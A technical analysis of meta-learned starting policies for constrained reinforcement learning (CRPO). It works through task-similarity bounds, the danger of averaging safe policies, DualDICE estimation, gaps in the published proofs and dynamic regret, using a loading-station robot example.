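Lemma 1 concerns the $T$ tasks that the learner has already met. A bound for the next task requires the tasks to come from a common source. If they are independent draws from one distribution, a standard conversion that Khodak and colleagues prove applies here, because $f_t$ is convex. If the learner starts a new task from the average of its $T$ earlier starting policies, the expected divergence exceeds that of the best fixed starting policy by at most $\text{Regret}_T/T$.

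### The best starting policy and what it saves

The minimum in $D^{*2}$ has a simple solution. Khodak and colleagues show that a weighted mean minimises a weighted sum of Bregman divergences. Since the starting policy can be set separately in each state, the best one is

$$\phi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_t\nu_t^*(s)\,\pi_t^*(a\mid s)}{\sum_t\nu_t^*(s)}.$$

Each task is weighted by the time its optimal policy spends in $s$. A uniform starting policy has a divergence of $\ln|A|$ minus the entropy of the optimal policy, so the divergence is at most $\ln|A|$. Therefore $D^{*2}$ cannot exceed $\ln|A|$, however different the tasks are.

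Suppose, for example, that a robot at a loading station makes one trip per time step, to the left, right, up or down, and always returns. The problem has a single state, so all the visitation weight falls on it. In some tasks the goods are on the left and a hazard is on the right, and in the others they are swapped. A trip to the goods earns a reward of 1, a trip into the hazard incurs a cost of 1, and the other two trips have no reward or cost. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a limit of 1 on the discounted cost, the robot may enter the hazard on up to a tenth of its trips. The optimal policy always goes to the goods, so it never enters the hazard.

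For such policies, $D^{*2}$ is the entropy of the mix of tasks. An even mix gives $\ln2=0.693$. If nine tasks in ten have their goods on the left, the entropy is $0.9\ln(1/0.9)+0.1\ln(1/0.1)=0.325$. A uniform start has a divergence of $\ln4=1.386$ in both cases. At the best step size, the number of updates needed for a given guarantee is proportional to the divergence. The table is scaled so that the uniform start needs 1,000 updates. It leaves out the outer learner's own regret, so its figures apply only after many tasks.

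| Starting policy (left, right, up, down) | Goods on the left / right | Average divergence | Updates for the same bound | Cost of the start if goods are left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | any mix | 1.386 | 1,000 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 500 | 5 / 5 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 235 | 1 / 9 |

The saving can be greater in larger problems. Groups of tasks with different optimal routes mostly visit different states. If the tasks in a group have the same optimal policy in the states that only that group visits, those states add nothing to $D^{*2}$, so only disagreement in shared states contributes.

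Ties can instead increase $D^*$, because when a task has several optimal policies, Khattar and colleagues assume the choice that makes $D^*$ largest. If the station had goods on both sides and no hazard, going left and going right would be equally good. An oracle that revealed each half the time would give $D^{*2}=0.693$ for identical tasks.

### An unsafe average of safe policies

The costs in the last column of the table are less encouraging. With an even mix, the best starting policy has an expected cost of 5 in every task, which is five times the limit and twice the cost of the uniform start. This happens even though both policies in the average have a cost of zero. With the 90/10 mix, the starting policy just meets the limit in the common tasks, but its cost is nine times the limit in the rare ones.

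If the optimal policy always takes one action, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the starting policy gives to that action. The divergence is the same whether the remaining probability goes to harmless or dangerous actions, because $f_t$ doesn't include costs.

The robot still makes some hazard trips while CRPO is removing them. With a step size of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.05, each cost update multiplies the odds of the hazard by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$. From the averaged start, the successive policies have costs of 5, 3.8, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 before the sixth passes the test at 0.76. From the uniform start, the costs are 2.5, 1.7 and 1.09, and the fourth policy passes at 0.69. Reward updates only lower the hazard's probability further, so no further violations occur. The total excess over the limit is 9.5 from the averaged start and 2.3 from the uniform one, so the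 averaged start leads to about four times the excess even though its divergence is half as large.

This doesn't contradict Lemma 1, which covers only the returned policy. But it gives less reason to expect that a closer starting policy also makes learning safer. The upper bound on the accumulated excess falls as the divergence shrinks, while the excess itself may rise.

Khattar and colleagues found that starting from a simple average of earlier policies did poorly even when the tasks were very similar. They suggest interference between tasks as a possible cause. The station example shows one way tasks could interfere, though their experiments don't isolate it.

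### Keeping every action possible

The averaged policies in the table never go up or down. If a later task had its goods at the top, the divergence between its optimal policy and such a starting policy would be infinite, and the CRPO bound would guarantee nothing. Khattar and colleagues therefore require every starting policy to give each action a probability of at least $\varrho>0$ in every state. This caps the divergence at $\ln(1/\varrho)$ and the length of the gradient of $f_t$ at $1/\varrho$. *Provable Guarantees* similarly requires that the divergence not change too steeply near the optima. *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandits* (2022) studies a setting where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Some of the divergences that suit this setting are also unbounded at the edge of the permitted set, and the existing ARUBA results don't cover them.

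The requirement rules out the simple strategy that worked for squared distance. Suppose the outer learner always starts from the last task's optimum, adjusted to respect a floor of $\varrho=0.01$. At the station, the remembered action then has a probability of 0.97. If the two kinds of task arrive at random and equally often, the next task's optimal action matches the remembered one half the time, giving a divergence of 0.03, and otherwise differs, giving 4.61. The average divergence is 2.32, which is higher than from a uniform start.

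A floor can also increase the averaged policy's divergence, because the definition of $D^{*2}$ allows every policy, including ones that the outer learner may not use. Mixing $\phi^*$ with the uniform policy gives $(1-|A|\varrho)\phi^*+\varrho$, which respects the floor and raises the divergence by at most $-\ln(1-|A|\varrho)$, or 0.041 for four actions and $\varrho=0.01$. The effect on $L_g^2$ is more serious, since $L_g^2$ can be as large as $1/\varrho^2=10{,}000$.

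This floor also reduces safety, because the robot must start every task with a policy that enters the hazard on at least one trip in a hundred, for a discounted cost of at least 0.1. If the limit were below 0.1, every permitted starting policy would violate it.

### The missing curvature

The term $\ln T/T$ in Lemma 1 rests on the claim that the floor makes $f_t$ strongly convex in the starting policy. It does not. The second derivative of $f_t$ with respect to the probability $\phi(a\mid s)$ is

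$$\frac{\nu_t^*(s)\,\pi_t^*(a\mid s)}{\phi(a\mid s)^2},$$

and this is zero for any action that the optimal policy never takes, whatever the floor. If the optimum at the station is always to go left, moving probability from up to down leaves the loss exactly as it was. A strongly convex loss has to curve upwards in every direction. The second derivative is also zero for all actions in a state that the optimal policy never visits.

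A footnote in the paper partly solves this problem by using the softmax parameters as the decision variable instead of the probabilities. The curvature within a state then depends on $\phi$, not on $\pi_t^*$, so actions with zero probability no longer cause a problem. Unvisited states still have no curvature, however, and optimal policies often avoid some states, especially when the constraints are meant to keep the agent out of them.

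What remains for online gradient descent is ordinary convexity. Khattar and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for that case elsewhere in their appendix, and it turns Lemma 1 into

$$\bar R_i\le\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+D^{*2}}\right).$$

After 10,000 tasks, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.01 and $\ln T/T$ is 0.0009. The limit for many tasks is the same, but the learner approaches it more slowly at the $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

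A different outer learner recovers the faster rate. Apart from a constant factor, $e^{-f_t(\phi)}$ is the product of the probabilities $\phi(a\mid s)$, each raised to the power $\nu_t^*(s)\pi_t^*(a\mid s)$. These powers add up to one, so the product is a weighted geometric mean, which is concave. For losses with this property, Khodak and colleagues cite a method called exponentially weighted online optimization, whose regret is at most $d\,(1+\ln(T+1))$ in $d$ dimensions. It plays the average of all possible decisions, weighted by how well each would have done so far. This normally requires an integral, but here the integral has a closed form:

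$$\pi_{t+1,0}(a\mid s)=\frac{1+\sum_{k\le t}\nu_k^*(s)\,\pi_k^*(a\mid s)}{|A|+\sum_{k\le t}\nu_k^*(s)}.$$

The rule is again the visitation-weighted average of the earlier optima, except that every action begins with one imaginary visit. A starting policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free probabilities, so the regret term in $X$ becomes

$$\frac{|S|(|A|-1)\big(1+\ln(T+1)\big)}{T}.$$

The constants $L_g$, $\mu_\pi$ and $\varrho$ no longer appear. A separate floor on action probabilities is also unnecessary, because after $t$ tasks every action still has a probability of at least $1/(t+|A|)$. At the station, the new term is 0.024 after 1,000 tasks, which is small compared with a $D^{*2}$ of 0.325. But because the term has a factor of $|S|$, a learner with thousands of states needs many thousands of tasks before the term becomes small.

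The rate in Lemma 1 is attainable, although the proof given for it fails. Like the lemma, the corrected proof assumes that the oracle's answers are exact.

### From the average to individual tasks

The terms in $\bar R_i$ are signed, so slack in one task can offset a violation in another. The bound on $\bar R_i$ also holds for the average violation with every negative excess counted as zero, because CRPO keeps the excess $J_{t,c_i}(\hat\pi_t)-d_{t,i}$ in each task below a positive tolerance $\eta_t$.

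Markov's inequality then limits the share of tasks with large violations. If non-negative numbers average at most $\varepsilon$, no more than a fraction $1/k$ of them can be $k\varepsilon$ or larger. So if $\varepsilon$ is the bound on $\bar R_i$ with its corrected constant, at most one task in ten can exceed a limit by $10\varepsilon$ or more.

The structure of the tolerance gives a slightly better figure. At the chosen step size, half of $\varepsilon$ comes from a term that is the same in every task, so

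$$\eta_t=\frac\varepsilon2\Big(1+\frac{f_t(\pi_{t,0})}{X}\Big).$$

A task can reach a violation of $k\varepsilon$ only if its divergence is at least $(2k-1)X$. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $1/(2k-1)$ of tasks have a divergence that large, or about 5 per cent for $k=10$. The fraction doesn't grow with the number of constraints, because one tolerance covers all the constraints in a task.

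These tasks are unlikely to be a random selection. With the 90/10 mix at the station, and after enough tasks for the outer regret to be negligible, the common tasks have a divergence of 0.105 and a tolerance of $0.66\varepsilon$, while the rare ones have a divergence of 2.30 and a tolerance of $4.0\varepsilon$. The average tolerance is $\varepsilon$, but the guarantee is about six times weaker for the rare tasks than for the common ones.

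Even this assumes that CRPO uses the right tolerance in each task, although the oracle reveals the optimum only after the last update. If the learner uses one tolerance throughout, it must be large enough for the most unusual task. The reward bound doesn't get worse, since a larger tolerance only reduces the number of cost updates, but the constraint bound at the station rises to $4.0\varepsilon$ for every task. If the learner can't rule out new kinds of task, the worst-case divergence for $\varrho=0.01$ requires a tolerance of about $7.6\varepsilon$. The guarantee on constraint violation therefore depends on the largest divergence again, which removes the advantage ARUBA gained by using the average.

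## Learning a starting policy from imperfect solutions

In practice, after $M$ updates of CRPO, the outer learner has only the returned policy $\hat\pi_t$ and a log $\mathcal D_t$ of the states, actions, rewards and costs recorded during those updates. It can't compute the loss $f_t$ in Lemma 1 because it doesn't have the optimal policy $\pi_t^*$ or the visitation distribution $\nu_t^*$.

CRPO draws the returned policy at random from the accepted list, so that policy can be a poor substitute for the optimum. Suppose a run at the loading station produces 20 policies, starting from the uniform policy with a step size of 0.05. CRPO may return the fourth, which is the first to pass the cost test and goes to the goods on only 31 per cent of trips, or the twentieth, which goes there on 99.9 per cent.

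Khattar and colleagues nevertheless use the returned policy in place of the optimal one. Their outer learner works with the loss

$$\hat f_t(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat\nu_t}\big[D_{KL}(\hat\pi_t\,|\,\phi)\big],$$

where $\hat\nu_t$ is an estimate of the visitation distribution of $\hat\pi_t$. Their analysis has to show how far this loss can be from $f_t$, and what the difference does to the bounds on reward and constraint violation.

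### One round of the algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the paper begins task $t$ by running CRPO from the starting policy $\pi_{t,0}$. The DualDICE method then estimates $\hat\nu_t$ from the log. The outer learner takes one or more steps of online gradient descent on $\hat f_t$ to get the starting policy for task $t+1$. It can adjust the step size for the next task in a similar way.

The gradient step has a simple form. If $\theta(s,a)$ are the softmax parameters of the starting policy $\phi$, then

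$$\frac{\partial\hat f_t}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\hat\nu_t(s)\big(\phi(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_t(a\mid s)\big).$$

Each step moves the starting policy towards the returned policy, and does so more in states where the returned policy spends more time. In the grid, suppose the probability of going right from the start cell is 0.5 under the starting policy and 0.1 under the returned policy. The start cell has a weight of 0.1, so one gradient step of size 1 lowers the starting policy's probability from 0.50 to 0.48. The hazard has a weight of only 0.009, so the policy there hardly changes.

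### Estimating where a policy spends its time

The log mixes data from all the policies that CRPO tried, so the share of logged steps in a state differs from the share of time that $\hat\pi_t$ would spend there. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, correct for this by estimating a density ratio,

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}.$$

The numerator is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the denominator is that pair's share of the log. Suppose the log comes from a robot that drove straight through the grid half the time, while the returned policy drives straight one time in ten. The hazard's share is 0.045 in the log and 0.009 under the returned policy, a ratio of 0.2, so each logged visit to the hazard should count as a fifth of a visit. Summing the corrected shares over all actions in a state gives $\hat\nu_t(s)$.

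An older approach multiplies the ratios of action probabilities along each logged run, but the variance of that product can grow exponentially with the length of the run. DualDICE starts instead from a fact about quadratics: for $m>0$, the expression $\tfrac12mx^2-nx$ is smallest at $x=n/m$. With the log's share as $m$ and the policy's share as $n$ for every pair, the function that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\mathcal D}}\big[x(s,a)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\hat\pi}}\big[x(s,a)\big]$$

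is therefore the density ratio.

The second expectation averages over the unknown distribution. Nachum and colleagues remove this dependence by writing $x(s,a)=z(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[z(s',a')]$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action $\hat\pi_t$ would take there. Along a run of $\hat\pi_t$, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only the value at the first step, so the second expectation equals $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[z(s_0,a_0)]$. The learner can estimate the second expectation from starting states and the first from logged transitions, without knowing which policy chose each logged action.

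The squared term contains an average over next states, and squaring a single logged sample would bias the estimate. The identity $\tfrac12x^2=\max_\zeta\,(x\zeta-\tfrac12\zeta^2)$ avoids this bias by replacing the square with a maximization over a second function $\zeta(s,a)$, which equals the density ratio at the solution.

The method requires the log to cover every state-action pair that $\hat\pi_t$ visits, and the ratio of each pair's frequency under $\hat\pi_t$ to its frequency in the log must stay below a finite constant. CRPO meets the first condition because $\hat\pi_t$ is one of the policies that produced the log. If all $M$ policies contributed equally, the ratio is at most $M$. Khattar and colleagues treat the largest ratio as a constant, although it could grow with $M$ under this bound.

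Estimated ratios can also be negative, which is impossible for true ratios. DualDICE produced some negative ratios in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026). A negative $\hat\nu_t(s)$ would push the starting policy away from the returned policy in state $s$, and the proofs assume that $\hat\nu_t(s)$ is never negative. Setting negative shares to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to one fixes this and at most doubles the total error.

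CRPO may not need density ratios. Each policy evaluation takes roughly $M$ steps, so the log contains about that many steps of $\hat\pi_t$ itself. If those runs begin in the task's starting states, a discounted count of visits has an error of order $1/\sqrt M$, the same order as DualDICE's sampling error. The learner could also run $\hat\pi_t$ for longer, since that policy's cost is already within the tolerance.

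### Three sources of error

Let $\tilde\nu_t$ be the true visitation distribution of $\hat\pi_t$. The difference between the two losses splits into three parts, each of which changes one ingredient:

$$\begin{aligned}f_t(\phi)-\hat f_t(\phi)=\;&\big(\mathbb{E}_{\nu_t^*}-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\nu_t}\big)\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*|\phi)\big]&&\text{(wrong visitation distribution)}\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\nu_t}-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu_t}\big)\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*|\phi)\big]&&\text{(estimation error)}\\&+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu_t}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*|\phi)-D_{KL}(\hat\pi_t|\phi)\big]&&\text{(wrong policy).}\end{aligned}$$

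Theorem 3.1 bounds the total for every permitted starting policy $\phi$:

$$\big|f_t(\phi)-\hat f_t(\phi)\big|\le\mathcal{O}\Big(h\big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt M}\big)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt M}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{opt}}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}\Big)=\epsilon_t.$$

$\epsilon_t$ is the inexactness of task $t$. The terms $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ come from DualDICE. The first measures how far from the solution its optimiser stops, and the second measures the error in representing $z$ and $\zeta$ with the chosen functions, such as neural networks. A richer network reduces $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ but may be harder to optimise. With finitely many states and actions, both terms can be zero, because a table can represent any function and the remaining problem is a system of linear equations.

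The function $h$ comes from the other two errors, and the theorem establishes little more than that it is increasing and continuous with $h(0)=0$.

### From a small shortfall to a nearby policy

CRPO guarantees that the returned policy has nearly the best reward and nearly satisfies the limits. The outer learner needs a policy whose actions resemble those of the optimal policy, which this guarantee doesn't always imply. If two routes have almost the same reward, a policy that takes the slightly worse one loses little reward but is a bad guide to the right starting policy.

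Khattar and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the reward, the costs and the policy are definable functions. Roughly, a definable function can be described finitely using polynomials and, in the larger classes, exponentials. Definable subsets of a line consist of finitely many points and intervals, which excludes functions such as $\sin(1/x)$ that oscillate infinitely often near zero. Finite CMDPs with softmax policies satisfy the assumption.

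Definable functions obey the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat they can be near an optimum. Let $g(x)\ge0$ be the gap between the value at $x$ and the best value. The inequality provides a function $h$ such that the rescaled gap $h(g(x))$ has a slope of at least 1 near the optimum, except at the optimum itself. A path of steepest descent on the rescaled gap is therefore no longer than the height it loses, so the distance from the returned policy $x$ to an optimum is at most $h(g(x))$. For example, if $g(x)=x^2$, then $h(s)=\sqrt s$ works because $\sqrt{x^2}=|x|$ has a slope of magnitude 1 away from zero.

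The returned policy may exceed a limit by as much as the tolerance, in which case the path would start outside the permitted set. The proof therefore raises the limits by the tolerance, though the algorithm does not. It then follows the path to an optimum of this relaxed problem and bounds the distance from there to an optimum of the original problem.

In the grid, the limit is 0.09 and the tolerance is 0.02. The original optimum goes right with probability 0.100, and the relaxed optimum with probability 0.122. Suppose CRPO returns a policy with a cost of 0.08, which goes right with probability 0.089. The proof bounds the distance from this policy to the original optimum by adding the distances from each to the relaxed optimum, which gives $0.033+0.022=0.055$. The true distance is 0.011.

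In Theorem 3.1, $h(1/\sqrt M)$ accounts for the distance to the relaxed optimum, and one of the $1/\sqrt M$ terms accounts for the distance back. The inequality holds only near the optimum, and the proof assumes that the returned policy is already there.

### What the unknown function can cost

In many cases $h$ is a power, $h(s)=s^{1-\theta}$ with $0\le\theta<1$. A larger $\theta$ means a flatter optimum. The table gives the resulting error $h(1/\sqrt M)$, with all constants set to one.

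| Gap near the optimum | $\theta$ | Error at $M=1{,}000{,}000$ | Updates for an error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0 | 0.001 | about $10^3$ |
| $x^2$ | 0.5 | 0.03 | about $10^6$ |
| $x^{10}$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | about $10^{30}$ |

Definability alone doesn't guarantee that $h$ is a power of $s$. The function $e^{-1/x^2}$ is definable in a class that includes exponentials, but its $h$ is $1/\sqrt{\ln(1/s)}$. The error would then be 0.38 after a million updates and still 0.27 after a trillion. So although Theorem 3.1 shows that the error from an imperfect policy goes to zero as $M$ grows, it gives no usable rate.

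### Gaps in the proof

The second part of the argument, from the relaxed optimum to the original one, has two weak steps. Khattar and colleagues claim that the optimal policy is a continuous function of the limits, and cite Berge's maximum theorem. But that theorem concerns the set of all optimal policies, and it implies a continuous function only when each limit has a single optimal policy. For example, at a station with goods on both sides and no hazard, a function could jump from "always left" at a limit of 1 to "always right" at 1.01 while still selecting an optimal policy at each limit.

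Choosing the original optimum nearest to the end of the path repairs this step. This choice is valid because CRPO's guarantee holds for any optimal policy. By Berge's theorem, relaxed optima approach the set of original optima as the tolerance shrinks, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

The next step, which is meant to supply the rate, has a gap. A definable function splits into finitely many smooth pieces, and the step relies on each piece being Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. The justification is that each piece is smooth on a bounded set, but a function can be smooth on a bounded set and still have unbounded slope. For example, $\sqrt x$ is smooth between 0 and 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0. The paper's appendix defines smoothness to include bounded derivatives, which would make the claim true by definition, but the theorem that produces the pieces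 doesn't guarantee bounded derivatives.

This can happen in a decision problem. Suppose a robot can't tell two cells apart and must go right with the same probability $x$ in both. It enters a hazard only if it goes right twice, so its cost is $x^2$ (ignoring discounting), while its reward is proportional to $x$. With a cost limit of zero, the optimum is $x=0$. Raising the limit by $\eta$ moves the optimum to $\sqrt\eta$, so a tolerance of 0.001 moves it by about 0.03. Since $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt M$, the corresponding term in Theorem 3.1 would be of order $M^{-1/4}$ instead of $M^{-1/2}$.

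A third problem, which affects even the simplest tasks, is that the proof measures distance between softmax parameters, which are infinite for a policy that gives any action zero probability. The optimal policy at the loading station always goes to the goods, so every policy that CRPO can return is infinitely far from it by this measure. Measuring distance between action probabilities avoids this problem.

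In the tabular case, a different argument fixes all three steps and gives an explicit rate. A policy can be described by the shares $d^\pi(s,a)=\nu^\pi(s)\pi(a\mid s)$. The expected reward, the expected costs and the conditions that make a set of shares achievable are all linear in these shares, so the CMDP is a linear program. Its optimal solutions are the achievable shares that keep every cost within its limit and earn at least the optimal reward. By Hoffman's bound, a standard result on linear inequalities, a point that violates such conditions by at most $\delta$ lies within $\kappa\delta$ of a point that satisfies them all. The returned policy violates them by order $1/\sqrt M$ on average over CRPO's draw, so its expected distance from an optimal solution is of order $\kappa_t/\sqrt M$.

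Turning this distance into a difference between losses adds a factor of $\ln M$, because the divergence changes very steeply in its first argument when a probability is near zero. (The printed proof misses this factor, since it applies a bound on the slope in the second argument.) Apart from the estimation error, the inexactness is then

$$\epsilon_t=\mathcal{O}\Big(\kappa_t\,\frac{\ln M}{\sqrt M}\Big).$$

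The repaired rate is almost as good as the first row of the table, and neither continuity nor $h$ plays any part in it.

The constant $\kappa_t$ can still be large. In the grid, the straight route is worth 0.171 more than the detour, so a reward gap of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 0.006 in the probability of going right. If the straight route were worth only 0.001 more, the same gap would be compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. When two routes are this close in value, the guarantee is vacuous even after a million updates.

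When states share parameters, as in a neural network, the problem is no longer a linear program. For functions built from polynomials, a related inequality, due to Łojasiewicz, bounds the distance to the nearest optimum by a power of the shortfall and violation. The inexactness from an imperfect policy is then of order $M^{-a/2}$, up to logarithms, where $a$ is between 0 and 1 and usually unknown.

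### The bound over many tasks

Let $\mathcal E_T=\sum_t\epsilon_t$ be the cumulative inexactness. Khattar and colleagues show (Lemma 2) that online gradient descent on the estimated losses, with step size of order $1/\sqrt T$, has static regret of order $\sqrt T+\mathcal E_T$ on the true losses. They prove this by treating the gradient of $\hat f_t$ as an approximate gradient of $f_t$ and repeating the usual argument with an extra error in each round.

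A shorter route leads directly to the main theorem. The estimated losses are themselves convex with gradients of length at most $L_g$, so the ordinary regret bound applies to them. Let $B$ be the diameter of the permitted set of starting policies, and define the empirical task similarity by

$$\hat D^{*2}=\min_\phi\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat f_t(\phi),$$

where the minimum is over starting policies that respect the floor on action probabilities. Each true loss exceeds its estimate by at most $\epsilon_t$, so

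$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\pi_{t,0})\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat f_t(\pi_{t,0})+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{T}\;\le\;\hat D^{*2}+\frac{BL_g}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{T}.$$

Call the right-hand side $\hat X$. It takes the place of $X$ in the proof of Lemma 1, and the rest of that proof is unchanged. With the step size $\alpha=\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^3\hat X/(2|S||A|M)}$, the result is

$$\bar R_i\;\le\;\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat X}{M}}\;=\;\mathcal{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat D^{*2}+T^{-1/2}+\mathcal E_T/T}{M}}\,\right).$$

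This is Theorem 3.2, which covers both the task-averaged optimality gap ($i=0$) and each task-averaged constraint violation. The published version again has $\sqrt8$ in place of $\sqrt{32}$. Its statement in the appendix also inverts the factor $|S||A|/(1-\gamma)^3$ in the step size, although the proof uses the correct form. At the loading station, this error would make the step size 4,000 times too large.

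The visitation-weighted average that achieved the faster rate with revealed optima also works with imperfect solutions, using $\hat\nu_t$ and $\hat\pi_t$ in place of $\nu_t^*$ and $\pi_t^*$, if the estimated shares are non-negative and sum to one. It reduces the $1/\sqrt T$ term to order $|S||A|\ln T/T$, so imperfect solutions don't cause that term. Without a fixed floor, the largest possible divergence grows like $\ln T$, and the inexactness may too.

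The average inexactness $\mathcal E_T/T$, however, doesn't fall merely because $T$ grows, since each new task adds its own error to the sum. It falls only when the learner solves each task more accurately, through more updates or better estimates of the visitation distribution. More tasks can help indirectly, if a closer starting policy lets CRPO get nearer to the optimum in the same number of updates. For identical tasks, the bound with revealed optima went to zero as $T$ grew, even at a fixed $M$, but with imperfect solutions it levels off at order $\sqrt{(\mathcal E_T/T)/M}$.

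For the loading station with a 90/10 mix of tasks, suppose $\hat D^{*2}=0.325$, $T=10{,}000$, $M=1{,}000{,}000$ and the remaining constants equal one. With exact solutions, the bound is 49 per cent of the bound for a uniform start. An average inexactness of 0.03 raises this to only 51 per cent, but 0.5 raises it to 78 per cent and removes more than half of the reduction.

### Empirical similarity and the step size

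The learner can compute $\hat D^*$ from its own data, whereas computing $D^*$ requires the unknown optima. But $\hat D^*$ can be small even for dissimilar tasks if CRPO barely moves from the starting policy, because the policies it returns then resemble one another.

For example, suppose the station has an even mix of tasks, and each run starts from the uniform policy and returns the first policy it accepts. Then $\hat D^{*2}$ is 0.08, while $D^{*2}$ is 0.69. Theorem 3.2 remains valid because the average inexactness must be at least the difference, about 0.61. But the learner can't observe the inexactness, so the part of the bound it can compute may be much smaller than the full bound.

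The choice of step size is also circular. The theorem sets $\alpha$ using $\hat D^*$ and $\mathcal E_T$, which depend on the policies returned in all $T$ tasks. Those policies themselves depend on $\alpha$, because CRPO uses it to produce them. The required value is therefore unknown in advance, and the proof doesn't show that a value satisfying the formula exists. Lemma 1 also assumed knowledge of $D^*$, but it avoided this circularity because $D^*$ depends only on the tasks.

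Fixing the step size before the first task removes the circularity, as would learning it along the way. Let $G>0$ be a guess at $\hat X$, and put it in the formula for $\alpha$. The same derivation gives

$$\bar R_i\;\le\;\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3M}}\;\cdot\;\frac12\left(\frac{\hat X}{\sqrt G}+\sqrt G\right),$$

where $\hat X$ is whatever value results from running with that step size. A guess that is four times too large or too small makes the bound only 25 per cent worse than a correct one. A very cautious guess loses more, because the term $\sqrt G$ remains however similar the tasks turn out to be. With $G=\ln4$, the largest value that $\hat D^{*2}$ can take at the station apart from the small effect of the floor, even identical tasks with exact solutions would at best halve the bound for a uniform start.

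## Tasks that change over time and learned step sizes

Lemma 1 and Theorem 3.2 compare the outer learner with a single starting policy used for all $T$ tasks. This is a weak standard when tasks drift, because the similarity measure $D^*$ does not depend on their order. Suppose the goods at the loading station are on the left for 5,000 tasks and on the right for the next 5,000. Half of the optimal policies always go left and half always go right, so $D^{*2}$ is 0.69, the same as if the goods had changed sides after every task.

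A learner can do much better here by starting each task from the last task's optimum. With a floor of 0.01 on action probabilities, the divergence is 0.03 while the goods don't move, and 4.61 in the one task just after they do. The average over all 10,000 tasks is 0.031, against 0.71 for the best fixed starting policy that respects the floor. The CRPO bound depends on the square root of the divergence, so it is nearly five times lower than for the fixed start. But if the goods change sides after every task, the last task's best action is always wrong, so the average divergence is 4.61 and the bound is 2.5 times higher than for the fixed start.

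### How far the optimum moves

To cover changing tasks, Khattar and colleagues compare the outer learner with a sequence of starting policies $\psi_1^*,\dots,\psi_T^*$, where $\psi_t^*$ minimises task $t$'s loss $f_t$. They measure the movement of this sequence by its path length $\mathcal P_T$, the total distance it moves, and by its squared path length $\mathcal S_T$, which adds up the squares of the separate moves:

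$$\mathcal S_T=\|\psi_2^*-\psi_1^*\|^2+\dots+\|\psi_T^*-\psi_{T-1}^*\|^2.$$

Squaring each distance makes small movements count for much less. In their example, the optimum moves by about $1/\sqrt T$ from each task to the next, so the path length is of order $\sqrt T$ while the squared path length stays constant. The table compares this case with the two cases at the station.

| Sequence of 10,000 tasks | Path length | Squared path length |
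|---|---|---|
| Goods change sides once | 1.36 | 1.84 |
| Optimum moves by 0.01 after every task | 100 | 1 |
| Goods change sides after every task | 13,600 | 18,400 |

With alternating tasks, both measures grow in proportion to $T$, and neither gives a useful bound.

The squared version suits slow drift because a smooth loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If the optimal policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a starting policy that is off by 0.01 has a divergence of only 0.0002. However, slow drift is unusual in a CMDP. The linear program from the previous section always has an optimal solution that randomises in at most $p$ states, one for each cost. In the grid, only the start cell needs a random choice, and its probabilities change smoothly with the limit. In every other state, the optimal action either stays the same or switches outright, and a switch has a squared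 length of nearly 2.

### The dynamic regret bound

Lemma 3 bounds the outer learner's dynamic regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\pi_{t,0})-\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\psi_t^*)\;\le\;\mathcal O\Big(\min\big(\mathcal S_T+\mathcal E_T,\;\mathcal P_T+\tilde{\mathcal E}_T\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal E_T$ is the cumulative inexactness and $\tilde{\mathcal E}_T=\sum_t\sqrt{\epsilon_t}$. The square root makes small errors count for more, so an inexactness of 0.01 contributes 0.1.

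The proof is in the appendix, as Theorem E.3. After each task, the outer learner takes $K$ gradient steps on that task's loss. If the loss is strongly convex, each step brings the starting policy closer to $\psi_t^*$ by at least a fixed proportion, and $K$ is large enough to halve the squared distance. The optimum then moves before the next task. Writing $\Delta_t$ for the distance between the starting policy and the optimum of task $t$, and leaving out the inexactness, this gives

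$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\frac{\Delta_t}{\sqrt2}+\|\psi_{t+1}^*-\psi_t^*\|.$$

Old errors therefore shrink geometrically, and summing over tasks gives $\sum_t\Delta_t\le3.42\,(\Delta_1+\mathcal P_T)$. Multiplying this bound by the largest gradient length $L_g$ gives a bound on regret.

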